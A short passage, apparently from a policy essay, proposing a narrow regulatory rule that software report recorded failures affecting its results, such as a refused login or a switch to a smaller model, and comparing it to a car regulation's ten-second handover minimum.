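A narrow rule would avoid many of these difficulties. It could require software to report a failure it has already recorded, such as a refused login, an unreadable file or a switch to a smaller model, if the failure affects the result. Estimates, such as the chance of running out of time, could stay voluntary because they produce more false alarms. Somebody would still have to decide which failures affect the result, and an inspector and a developer might disagree about a duplicate receipt. Regulators could settle such questions more easily for one kind of system at a time. The car regulation can set a minimum of ten seconds because its drafters knew what the operator would have to do and what the car could do if nobody responded.
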